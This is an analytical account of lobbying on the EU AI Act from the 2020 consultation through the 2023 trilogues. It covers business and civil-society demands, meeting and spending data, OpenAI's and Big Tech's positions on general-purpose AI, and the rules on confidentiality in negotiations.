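Renda and colleagues give the best account of what organisations had said on these subjects. They noted up to three main points from each position paper and also searched every paper for positions on selected topics. Most papers did not mention most of the topics, so the counts are minimums, and many are small.

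Respondents started from the High-Level Expert Group's definition of AI because the White Paper had none of its own. At least 37 papers called the definition too broad and 27 too narrow. Business groups mostly thought it too broad, by 24 to five, and some wanted to limit it to machine learning. NGOs and academics mostly thought it too narrow, because it might miss simpler automated systems that also make decisions about people.

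The Commission went against most of the business groups that had commented by proposing a definition of AI broad enough that even a fairly simple statistical model could count. The proposal limited the effect of this definition by applying its strict requirements only to high-risk systems. A bank using an old-fashioned statistical model to score loan applicants would have had to meet them, because credit scoring was on the list of high-risk uses, but a shop using the same methods to predict sales would not.

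Most business respondents had wanted the strict requirements limited to high-risk AI. The impact assessment considered options from a voluntary label to requirements for all AI, and the Commission chose requirements for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. Business gained little from the consultation on this point, however, because the White Paper had already proposed this approach. In October 2020, fourteen governments, including those of Denmark, France and the Netherlands, signed a paper that favoured self-regulation, voluntary labels and other "soft law". The Commission would need many of their votes in the Council, so it had reasons to keep the rules narrow even without requests from business.

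#### The high-risk list

The most common complaint in the position papers, made in at least 74 of the 408, was that the White Paper had not defined "high-risk" well enough. It came from every type of respondent. The White Paper's test combined the sector with the use. The journalist Samuel Stolton, reporting on the consultation, gave healthcare, transport and policing as examples of critical sectors, and the risk of death or injury as an example of what made a use critical. A hospital's appointment system would meet the sector criterion but probably not the use criterion.

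At least 19 papers called this approach inadequate. At least five large companies and business associations wanted risk judged by the context of each use rather than by sector. Of the three small companies that commented, two preferred judging by sector, perhaps because sectors are easier to check. Several respondents wanted more than two levels of risk, and at least six cited a German expert commission that had recommended five levels.

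The Commission replaced the test with two lists. One covered AI in products such as medical devices and machinery that already needed outside testing under EU law. The other named particular uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Companies could look up whether the law applied to them, and campaigners saw border control and welfare benefits included. But anything not on the lists, such as software that sets insurance premiums, did not have to meet the requirements. The Commission could later add uses within the eight areas, but not new areas.

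Since nearly everyone had asked for more clarity, a study that counted this as a success would have to credit both sides.

#### Self-assessment or outside checks

The White Paper had left open who would carry out the assessment. In the fixed answers, according to the Commission's summary, 28% of respondents supported outside assessment of high-risk AI and 21% supported self-assessment by the company. A larger group, 62%, wanted a combination of checks before and after a system goes on sale, an answer that does not settle who does the checking. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers.)

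In written suggestions on assessing compliance, more respondents also called for independent external assessment (32) than warned against burdensome procedures (29). Renda and colleagues note that NGOs had partly coordinated the calls for independent assessment, although some car makers wanted it too. On a separate question about enforcement, 14 respondents favoured self-assessment and 11 favoured independent bodies or experts.

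The Commission described the result differently in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal. It reported that more than half of those with an explicit opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment beforehand combined with enforcement afterwards. This may be an accurate count of some of the comments. In the fixed answers, however, more respondents had picked outside assessment, so anyone who read only the memorandum would think that self-assessment had been more popular than it was.

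Under the proposal, providers would assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves. An outside body would have to check remote biometric identification systems unless the provider had fully applied official technical standards. Products that already needed outside testing would still need it. Self-assessment was the clearest gain for business compared with the White Paper, and it disappointed both the NGOs and Parliament.

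The US Chamber of Commerce had warned in its submission that approval by regulators would be "a significant bottleneck". The Commission's own study gave this some support, finding that qualified testing bodies were in "extremely short supply" and that an outside examination might cost €16,800 to €23,000 for a system that had cost €170,000 to develop. The Commission therefore had a practical reason to choose self-assessment, but industry had helped to supply it, since the researchers had tested their cost estimates at workshops with companies, testing bodies and standards organisations. The shortage was probably real, but officials who heard mainly about the cost of outside checks would find it easy to decide against them.

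#### Remote biometric identification

Civil society groups campaigned hardest on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a police database. In its submission, Access Now repeated its call for outright bans on certain technologies.

The 93 position papers that mentioned remote biometric identification included at least 19 in favour of banning it in public places, seven in favour of a moratorium, and 19 in favour of allowing it under tight rules. NGOs wrote almost half of the papers supporting a ban, while only one of the 34 business groups that raised the subject supported one. Support for a ban was much higher in the questionnaire, where the Commission reported it at 28%, with another 29% wanting EU rules or guidelines before the technology was used in public. Many questionnaire respondents were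 private citizens, who rarely send position papers. An official who relied on the papers would have seen a few dozen organisations asking for a ban and missed the hundreds of people who supported one in the questionnaire.

The proposal prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for particular victims of crime such as missing children, to prevent an imminent attack or threat to life, or to find people suspected of serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use in advance. The prohibition did not apply to recordings that police examined later, or to private companies. The proposal classified systems for these uses as high-risk but allowed them, so a supermarket could still have used facial recognition if it complied with data protection law.

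Whether campaigners won depends on what the 2021 proposal is compared with. In the White Paper, the Commission had promised only a debate, so the proposal's partial ban was a gain. But an earlier draft of the White Paper, leaked in January 2020, had raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, by both public and private users. The ban proposed in 2021 was narrower than that, though permanent.

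The evidence of a late change is better for remote biometric identification than for the other subjects. A draft that leaked a week before publication required special authorisation for it but did not list it among the prohibited practices. Forty members of Parliament wrote to the Commission almost at once, asking for a ban on biometric surveillance in public. The Commission then published a text that included the partial ban. Public pressure may have caused this, but the leaked draft was already months old, so officials could have added the ban before the leak.

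### Two student theses on who succeeded

Few researchers have systematically compared the consultation with the law that followed. Two master's students have tried, but their methods can support only modest conclusions.

*What Survives Legalisation?*, a Leiden University thesis (Lake, 2026), compares 326 position papers with the Act as adopted in 2024. Lake argues that lawmakers kept the claims they could turn into workable legal duties, whoever had made them, and dropped broad statements about ethics or innovation. If this is right, a demand that companies keep records for inspectors could become law whether it comes from a charity or a bank, while a demand for "trustworthy AI" would not.

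To test the idea, Lake used a program that assigned each sentence to a theme by searching for keywords. He then sorted the papers into six clusters with similar mixes of themes, and measured how closely each cluster resembled the White paper and the final Act. The largest cluster, on standards, certification and the design of oversight, mixed companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. Its resemblance to the official text fell the least between the White Paper and the Act. Resemblance fell more for the rights cluster, and most for the innovation and industry clusters. Companies and business associations had written about 70% of the papers in the industry cluster, so the result is some evidence against the view that business dictated the Act.

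This is weak evidence, though, partly because of the keywords. A sentence could count as about governance if it contained the word "regulation" or "regulatory". The Act is legally a regulation and its text uses the phrase "this Regulation" throughout, so the governance theme was almost bound to grow whatever the Act required. The program also did not distinguish support from opposition, so a paper in favor of outside certification and one against it would both count as discussing certification. Suresh and colleagues similarly found that speeches and lobbying papers with opposite aims could look alike.

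Lake accepts that similar themes cannot show causation, but he is less careful when he rules out other explanations. He writes that the pattern already appears in the Commission's proposal, but he analysed only the White Paper and the final Act, so he cannot separate the Commission's choices from three years of changes by Parliament and the Council. The thesis is also unclear about how much text the results are based on. According to the main text, the program coded about 9% of sentences, but the appendix implies that it coded about half of the sentences in a typical paper.

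Even if lawmakers do prefer workable legal claims, this preference could favour companies, which may find it easier to supply finished legal wording. Lake recognises that organisations differ in this ability and recommends that the Commission help respondents put their concerns in legal terms. He also thinks his program may have missed some of the more precise legal drafting by law firms and business associations, which would make them look less successful than they were.

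Recent American research suggests that if businesses have an advantage, it does not come from citing more evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than universities, public bodies and civil society groups did. The study has no European data, and it counts references, so it would miss skilful drafting and a company's unpublished knowledge of its own products.

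The 2021 proposal is a better test of Lake's argument than the themes are. NGOs had asked for independent checks on high-risk AI and for assessments of its effects on fundamental rights. Both are easy to write as legal duties, since EU law already required outside testing of many products and the GDPR required companies to assess the effects of risky data processing. But the Commission left most independent checks out of its proposal, along with any separate duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Putting a demand in legal form may have helped, but it was not enough to secure either demand in full.

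In *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a Lund University thesis, Loehr (2022) used computer-assisted text analysis to study how successfully groups had shaped the AI Act through the consultation. The coalition of civil society groups was smaller than its opponents but did better than Loehr had expected. This finding is consistent with the mixed outcome of the proposal, but it does not show that civil society caused any of it. The thesis appeared two years before the EU adopted the Act, so it does not cover the final outcome. Loehr argues that using algorithms instead of interviews avoids bias, but the dispute over Wordfish showed that a program's assumptions can affect the results too.

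### The feedback on the proposal

The Commission invited comments on the finished proposal until August 2021 and received 304, about a quarter as many as on the White Paper. Companies and business associations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, were again the largest group. Civil society respondents included EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. This time respondents could submit only a comment and an attachment, with no questionnaire, so their replies cannot be scored the way Tallberg and colleagues scored those of 2020.

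Some business groups were satisfied with much of the proposal. CIPL (2021), a think tank that has many large technology companies among its members, was "pleased to see" that the Act included several of its recommendations. It welcomed the focus on high-risk uses instead of whole sectors or the technology itself, and the reliance on technical standards. This shows preference attainment but is not evidence of influence, because CIPL had published those recommendations in March 2021, a month before the proposal, and the Commission had proposed a risk-based approach more than a year earlier.

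Other industry-friendly groups criticised the Act's expected cost. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had criticised Parliament's robotics questionnaire, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It based this on figures that Renda and colleagues had produced for the Commission. Some of those researchers replied that the think tank had misused their work, in part because their highest figures were for companies that did not yet meet any of the law's requirements. In their study, they had expected existing good practice and experience to reduce the costs by about 36% by 2025.

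Civil society groups wanted more prohibitions and fewer exceptions, especially for facial recognition. The EU's data protection authorities supported them in June 2021, calling for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places, which would have covered private companies as well as the police.

National governments mostly sent their comments through other channels. The Council of the EU's *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (November 2021), marked for restricted distribution, contains Denmark's remarks on the first 29 articles, sent to the Council working party negotiating the text. The 304 public comments therefore leave out most of the governments that would vote on the law, and any requests that companies had persuaded those governments to make.

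The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, pointed out in its comments that the proposal regulated each system according to its intended purpose, a problem few others had noticed. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could write advertisements, answer medical questions or screen job applications, and OpenAI did not have to choose one purpose for it.

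## Lobbying over the AI Act's amendments, 2021 to June 2023

The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council's decision, and the models behind such chatbots soon became the main subject of the lobbying. Business gained a narrower definition of AI than the Commission had proposed, and a way for some systems to escape the high-risk category. Civil society groups gained further bans and a duty to assess effects on people's rights, mostly in Parliament's text. Public evidence of who lobbied comes largely from the Transparency Register and published lists of meetings, both of which had big gaps in these years.

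### What the register and the meeting lists record

Organisations report their own interests, lobbying staff and finances in the Transparency Register. Companies and trade associations estimate what they spend each year on lobbying the EU and pick a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999. A joint secretariat checks some of the entries, but it cannot fine anyone for a false entry.

In 2021 the Council joined Parliament and the Commission in running the register, and the three institutions agreed to make registration a condition for certain kinds of lobbying, though each could choose which kinds. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget. The register therefore no longer allows a direct comparison of industry and civil society spending on lobbying, which would make Ruohonen's study of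 their resources harder to repeat.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances and management, reported on the EU's transparency register in April 2024. According to The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU’s untransparent transparency register*, lobbyists had to register only to meet staff at the rank of director-general or above. The institutions published only scheduled meetings and did not have to formally record chance encounters, unscheduled calls or emails. The auditors also found that a third of registered NGOs did not disclose their funding sources, because they had declared that they represented only their own interests or those of their members. The institutions accepted some of the auditors' recommendations only in part and rejected others.

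For the AI Act, the most serious gap in lobbying records is probably in the national capitals. The EU's register and meeting lists contain very little about who lobbies the ministries that instruct the Council's negotiators, so researchers have to rely on each country's own transparency rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, asked the Swedish government for papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to governments in 2023, and obtained them.

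The EU has since tightened its lobbying rules. In September 2023, after a bribery scandal, Parliament adopted a general duty for members to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish the meetings with minutes. In *Who really has the EU's ear*, an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counts 27,523 Commission meetings under the new rules by April 2026, more than in the previous Commission's whole term. The lists from the years of the AI Act must therefore have missed many contacts.

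### What the technology industry declares

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl regularly add up the lobbying budgets of companies and associations that lobby on EU digital policy. The total rose 55.6% in four years, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The budgets are declared in bands, and the two groups count the bottom of each band, except for the lowest, where they use the middle. They call the result a conservative estimate in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023).

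Part of the rise comes from a longer list of organisations. The 2023 total covered 651 organisations and the 2025 total covered 733, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). The average declared budget therefore rose by about 19% in those two years, from roughly €174,000 to €206,000, while the total rose by 34%. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

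The spending is also very concentrated. The ten largest spenders accounted for €40 million of the €113 million in 2023. Meta's declared budget rose from €5.5 million in the 2021 study to €8 million in 2023 and €10 million by 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

These totals don't show how much companies spent on lobbying over the AI Act, because they cover everything a company lobbies the EU about. In 2021 and 2022 that included the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Organisations also declare their spending for the last year they have figures for, so the 2023 total mostly covers 2022, before the arguments over ChatGPT.

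The known errors in declared budgets are mostly overstatements, although the two campaign groups worry mainly that companies declare too little. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, reports the results of the groups' complaints to the register's secretariat about suspicious entries from all industries. Organisations added €2.45 million to their declared budgets, while reductions and deleted entries came to about €45 million. The groups chose which entries to complain about, so this is not a fair sample of the register. Still, a total based on the bottom of each band is not necessarily too low.

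In the newest figures, from May 2026, the 23 largest technology spenders were declaring €73 million, 58% more than in 2020. The €73 million total is not comparable with the €151 million for 2025, because it leaves out every organisation that declared less than €1 million.

### Meetings about AI

The most widely quoted counts of meetings on AI come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which appeared during the final negotiations in late 2023. The counts are based on members' published meetings, as gathered on 12 October by Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its title or the related file mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language, then classified the lobbyists using public information.

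By this count, members of Parliament had 277 meetings about AI in 2023, 225 of them before Parliament voted in June. Companies and trade associations attended 185 of the 277, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. The remaining meetings, a little under a quarter, were with academics, public bodies or lobbyists whom Corporate Europe Observatory could not classify.

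The method misses meetings that members recorded under vaguer titles such as "digital policy", and it includes meetings on AI that had nothing to do with the Act. A bigger problem is that most of the meetings took place before Parliament required all its members to publish them, so the rise in industry's share may partly reflect a change in which members published theirs. Still, a rise is plausible, since ChatGPT had given the largest technology companies a new reason to lobby.

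Industry's share of meetings was higher in the Commission. Of 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Industry's share was just under 87%, though other accounts usually say 86%, compared with the 75% that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had found for the two platform laws. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their advisers.

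In an article published shortly before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory put industry's share of the meetings in 2023 at 78%. The article didn't describe its method or mention the earlier figure. The first count came out before the end of 2023, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that the second covers the whole year. Thirty more meetings, half of them with industry, would have lowered the share to 78%. The group may also have classified some organisations differently. The higher figure is best quoted with a note that it covers only part of 2023.

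Classifying lobbyists by type also does not show whose views they represent. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies, argues that technology companies amplify their message through think tanks they fund. One of its examples is the Center for Data Innovation, which had estimated that the AI Act would cost €31 billion. The think tank's parent organisation, ITIF, called the suggestion that its funders decide its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had sometimes criticised large technology companies. Both positions can be true, because a company can fund researchers who already agree with it.

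### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

The Commission's proposal tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, and the Future of Life Institute had warned that these duties would therefore not cover models such as GPT-3. If a recruitment start-up used GPT-3 to build a tool that sorts job applications, the start-up would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to document the training data and look for bias in it. But OpenAI chose the data, and the start-up might never see it. The institute wanted the law to put duties on the model's developer as well.

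Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to stay with whoever put a model to a risky use. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a document Google sent to commissioners' offices in the summer of 2022, in which the company argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and so not high-risk in themselves. In an industry letter that year, Microsoft and other signatories said developers could not foresee everything their customers would build. The Software Alliance, a lobby group that Microsoft founded, also asked for the duties to fall on the user that chose a high-risk purpose.

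This argument is reasonable for some duties. OpenAI cannot know whether a customer's recruiters check the tool's rejections. But it could test GPT-3 for bias and describe the training data without knowing anything about the customer. More than 50 institutions and AI experts made a similar point in an open letter in April 2023, arguing that excluding general-purpose AI would exempt the companies that make the most important choices about how a model works. Putting every duty on deployers, the businesses and authorities that use an AI system, would also have moved costs from very large companies to much smaller ones.

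The Council's position on general-purpose AI systems changed more than once. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that placing such a system on the market should not by itself bring it under the Act, which was close to what Google and Microsoft wanted. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to these systems. The Future of Life Institute had argued for this kind of change, but so had others, and the problem was easy to see once someone had pointed it out.

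The institute's best-known intervention was an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Twelve members of Parliament who worked on the Act, including its two rapporteurs, replied in April that they shared some of the concerns in the letter and would write rules for such models. The rapporteurs had by then proposed obligations for general-purpose AI, so the idea cannot have come from the letter, though the letter may have made those rules easier to defend.

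### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper on the Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in full in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

In the paper, OpenAI mainly objected to a proposed amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It wanted lawmakers to drop the amendment and rely on the duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI. It asked for exceptions in employment and education, so that drafting a job description or suggesting exam questions for a teacher to check would not count as high-risk. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

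Parliament's text of June 2023 did not include the amendment. The text put "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks, in a separate category with fewer duties than high-risk systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported this. Lawmakers also added an exemption. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on systems that merely help people make decisions. Sarah Chander of EDRi said the company got what it had asked for.

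OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the Act had changed a great deal since then. Parliament's text was its position for the negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text of the law.

It is harder to show that OpenAI caused these changes. The company had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament made the decision about generative systems. The paper had not settled the matter in Parliament either. By March 2023 the rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were again proposing to make systems like ChatGPT high-risk. Axel Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". The rapporteurs wanted a broad majority, so they had a reason to compromise with members like Voss regardless of what OpenAI did.

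In March 2023, members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI, the most in any month covered by *Byte by byte*. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that in the following months Parliament dropped the rapporteurs' proposal to treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. This is possible, but the proposal also explains why there were so many meetings, and companies would have asked for them whether or not they persuaded anyone.

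There is little evidence of what lobbyists said in those meetings, because freedom of information requests do not cover members of Parliament as they do the Commission. However, the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak described hers to Corporate Europe Observatory. She said that Microsoft's ethics staff had asked for voluntary commitments instead of binding ones, and that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and called for "flexibility".

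The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 was better for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft than the rapporteurs' plan of March 2023, but worse than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had contained no duties for general-purpose models. Microsoft had signed a letter saying the Act did not need a section on such models. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the remark.

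### What civil society asked for

On 30 November 2021, a coalition of civil society groups published a joint statement on the AI Act. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several others had drafted the statement. EDRi's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) puts the number of organisations at 114, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) refers to EDRi and 119 others.

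The groups wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public places that applied to companies as well as the police, covered recordings as well as live video, and had no exceptions. They also asked for bans on emotion recognition, on predicting crime with AI, and on profiling migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum. They wanted healthcare and insurance added to the high-risk areas, and a simple way to extend the list of banned practices.

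In the statement, the groups also asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, a deployer would have to work out which groups it might affect and how, and publish the results in the EU's database. For example, a city that wanted to use AI to look for benefit fraud might have to consider whether the system would wrongly flag people with irregular incomes. The groups argued that a developer could not foresee such effects, because much of the risk depends on how and where the deployer uses the system.

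Google and Microsoft made nearly the same point about general-purpose AI as the civil society groups, but the companies wanted deployers to carry the duties instead of developers, while the groups wanted both to carry them. The groups' statement did not mention general-purpose AI, so the companies' main opponents on the issue at first were the Future of Life Institute and some Council governments.

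Parliament had already supported many of the groups' ideas in a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law, which it adopted on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248. The resolution asked the Commission to ban any police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. It opposed using AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past data and called for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before police or courts start using an AI system.

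### The Council's and Parliament's positions

The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The table compares the two texts with what outside groups had asked for.

| Subject | Request | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
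|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A narrower one (most business groups) | Machine learning and systems based on logic or knowledge | Machines with some autonomy, close to the OECD's definition |
| High-risk list | Exceptions for minor uses (OpenAI and others) | Exception for systems unlikely to cause serious harm | Exception for systems without a significant risk, if the provider notifies the authorities |
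| General-purpose AI | Duties on deployers (Google, Microsoft) or also on developers (Future of Life Institute) | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Separate duties for developers of foundation models |
| Live facial recognition in public | Full ban (civil society) | Ban for police, with exceptions | Full ban |
| Emotion recognition | Full ban (civil society) | Duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
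| Social scoring by companies | Ban (civil society) | Ban | Ban |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty on all deployers of high-risk AI (civil society) | None | Duty on most deployers of high-risk AI |

In *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), Wilson Sonsini, a law firm with many technology clients, judged the Council's text broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. The Council itself described many requirements for high-risk systems as less burdensome than before. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, praised the definition of AI and the high-risk classification but was still "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction. Lobby groups have little reason to sound satisfied during negotiations, so the praise is probably more informative than the complaint.

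The Council put off the difficult decisions on general-purpose AI. Under its text, some of the high-risk requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted outsiders, studied the effects and adopted an implementing act specifying how (*Council of EU*, 2022). Big technology companies had lobbied hard against these requirements, and the US government had sent the Council its own suggestions. But there may be other reasons for the delay. The 27 governments agreed the text within days of ChatGPT's release, when few ministers would have seen much urgency, and delay is a common way for them to deal with a technical question.

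Civil society gained more from the Council than the Council's reputation suggests. The governments extended the ban on social scoring to companies and added protection from manipulative AI for people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. They also required some public bodies to register the high-risk systems they used, and let anyone complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act. Each of these changes at least partly matched a request in the 2021 statement. None of them greatly restricted the police, for whom the governments added new exceptions. The governments also explicitly excluded national security from the Act.

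Parliament went much further on surveillance. Its text banned live biometric identification in public altogether and allowed its use on recordings only for prosecuting serious crimes, with a court's permission (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). It also banned AI that sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and some forms of predictive policing. France lobbied Parliament hard to soften the limits on biometric surveillance, according to the Green European Journal. In the plenary vote, the European People's Party tried and failed to restore exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist attacks.

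These bans were a large gain for civil society compared with the Commission's proposal. They are weaker evidence that the November 2021 statement influenced Parliament, because Parliament had called for limits on police surveillance eight weeks earlier. Previous campaigns may have helped build the majority for that call. Parliament also accepted only some of the coalition's demands, refusing one of the main ones, a ban on profiling migrants.

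The evidence of influence is better for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament's 2021 resolution had asked for one only in policing and the courts, whereas the coalition asked for one from everyone who deployed high-risk AI. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that members stressed the importance of such assessments in June 2022, when two committees debated some 3,000 amendments to the Act. Parliament's final position required them from companies as well as public bodies. This sequence fits the idea that civil society persuaded Parliament to widen the duty, though members familiar with the GDPR's similar assessments could have thought of it themselves.

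Parliament's rules for foundation models were also substantive. Developers would have had to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. Researchers at Stanford University found that most developers did not yet meet the requirements, but EDRi complained that the rules covered far fewer systems than Parliament's earlier drafts had.

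The exception to the high-risk list was probably the industry gain most likely to survive negotiations. The Commission's proposal had treated every system in a listed use as high-risk, but both the Council and Parliament wanted to exempt some. Negotiators in the second half of 2023 therefore had to decide how wide the exception should be and who would check that companies were using it honestly.

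## The closed negotiations of 2023 and the final AI Act

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the text of the AI Act in closed trilogues between June and December 2023. Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition in public and accepted lighter duties for most general-purpose AI models. It kept a public summary of training data and a narrower version of the fundamental rights impact assessment, neither of which had been in the Council's text. The negotiators published no minutes, so most of the evidence on lobbying comes from leaks and freedom of information requests.

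### Who gains from closed talks

Closed deals between Parliament and the Council became normal within about ten years. *The Informal Politics of Legislation* (Reh, Héritier and colleagues, 2013) studied 797 laws that the two institutions negotiated between 1999 and 2009. By the 2004–2009 term, 72% were early agreements, which negotiators had settled informally. Reh and colleagues could not explain the trend by the kind of issue at stake or by the privileged position of particular actors. Habit seemed to matter, since the institutions used early agreements more often the longer the option had existed. The study helps explain when politicians make closed deals, but not who benefits from them.

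Informal deals may benefit the political centre inside Parliament. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2016), in *The growth of informal EU decision-making has empowered centrist parties*, found that such deals had made the three centrist groups more cohesive. Parliament as a whole may gain too. Häge and Kaeding, in *Reconsidering the European Parliament's legislative influence*, found that Parliament had more influence when it reached an early agreement than when talks went to conciliation, the last stage of the formal procedure, but they compared only two negotiations, both on transport.

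In a trilogue, negotiators work through the four-column document provision by provision. Staff first compare Parliament's and the Council's texts and list what the politicians need to settle. After each political meeting, staff meet again to turn the agreement into legal wording, and the cycle repeats. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood's *The Culture of Trilogues*, based on 34 interviews held in 2014, puts a typical negotiation at 10 to 15 meetings, most of them technical. A complicated law can take more than 40 political meetings.

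Whoever writes the fourth column has some power over the result. If politicians agree that police may use facial recognition "in serious cases", for example, the drafter then has to decide whether that includes burglary. Pervenche Berès, the former chair of Parliament's economic committee, said "tell me who wrote the rule, and I'll tell you what's in it". For this reason, the committee insisted that its own staff update the column and refused to consider versions from the Council's staff.

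Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood concluded that trilogues had made Parliament more confident and the Council less so. Parliament sends a team of 20 to 30 elected politicians and staff, while the Council usually sends one to three civil servants. An official at one country's mission in Brussels described a game between an "adult" Council and a "teenage Parliament", in which Parliament starts from an extreme position so that it can give way later. If that is right, comparing a final law with Parliament's opening text will overstate what Parliament lost.

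The meetings are also less private than "closed" suggests. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood heard that 30 to 50 people attend an ordinary political trilogue and "easily 100" attend a contentious one. They also heard that, in practice, anyone with a Parliament badge could get in.

Lobbyists can find out what is happening in the closed negotiations, known as trilogues, if they know the right people. *In the Shadow of Public Opinion* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2019) drew on 87 interviews with people inside and outside trilogues, including 38 with business associations, trade unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Most of these organisations said they could get information in exchange for useful analysis, at least if they had an office in Brussels and agreed with the person they were asking. Consultancies, which work mainly for business, had the least trouble. One official from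 a smaller country said that his colleagues' lack of expertise in subjects such as IT "makes us attractive targets for lobbying".

Earlier studies had suggested that trilogues favour business over other interests, because negotiators in a hurry need detailed technical advice. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning found some support for this, but also for the opposite view. Members of Parliament can threaten a public dispute if governments reject a popular demand, and NGOs help make the threat credible. One NGO said it often carried messages from Parliament to the Council and had once been "almost negotiating for the negotiator". These findings are preliminary and come from interviews, in which lobbyists may exaggerate how well connected they are. The interviews also do not show whose wording ended up in the law.

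### Confidentiality and access to documents

Defenders of closed talks usually argue that negotiators need room to try out concessions. A member of Parliament might accept an exception for counter-terrorism in return for an impact assessment, but only if governments agree to both. If the exception appeared online before governments had replied, her supporters would attack it as a surrender, and she might have to withdraw it. In public talks, negotiators may also spend more time addressing their voters than each other.

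This is a good reason to keep an offer confidential for a few weeks, but not permanently. It also assumes that only the negotiators see the offer. If well-connected lobbyists see the fourth column anyway, confidentiality mostly excludes people without such contacts.

In 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, asked them to publish in one database the trilogue agendas, four-column documents, final compromise texts and names of the political decision-makers involved. She accepted that they might have to withhold some documents until the talks had ended.

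The EU's General Court went further in 2018, when it annulled Parliament's refusal to give Emilio De Capitani, a retired Parliament official, full access to four-column documents (case T-540/15). According to Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, the Court treated trilogues as a regular part of lawmaking, which the Council had disputed, and found that the institutions were in effect presuming that nothing should be disclosed. Parliament can still withhold a document, but it has to show why disclosing that particular document would do serious harm.

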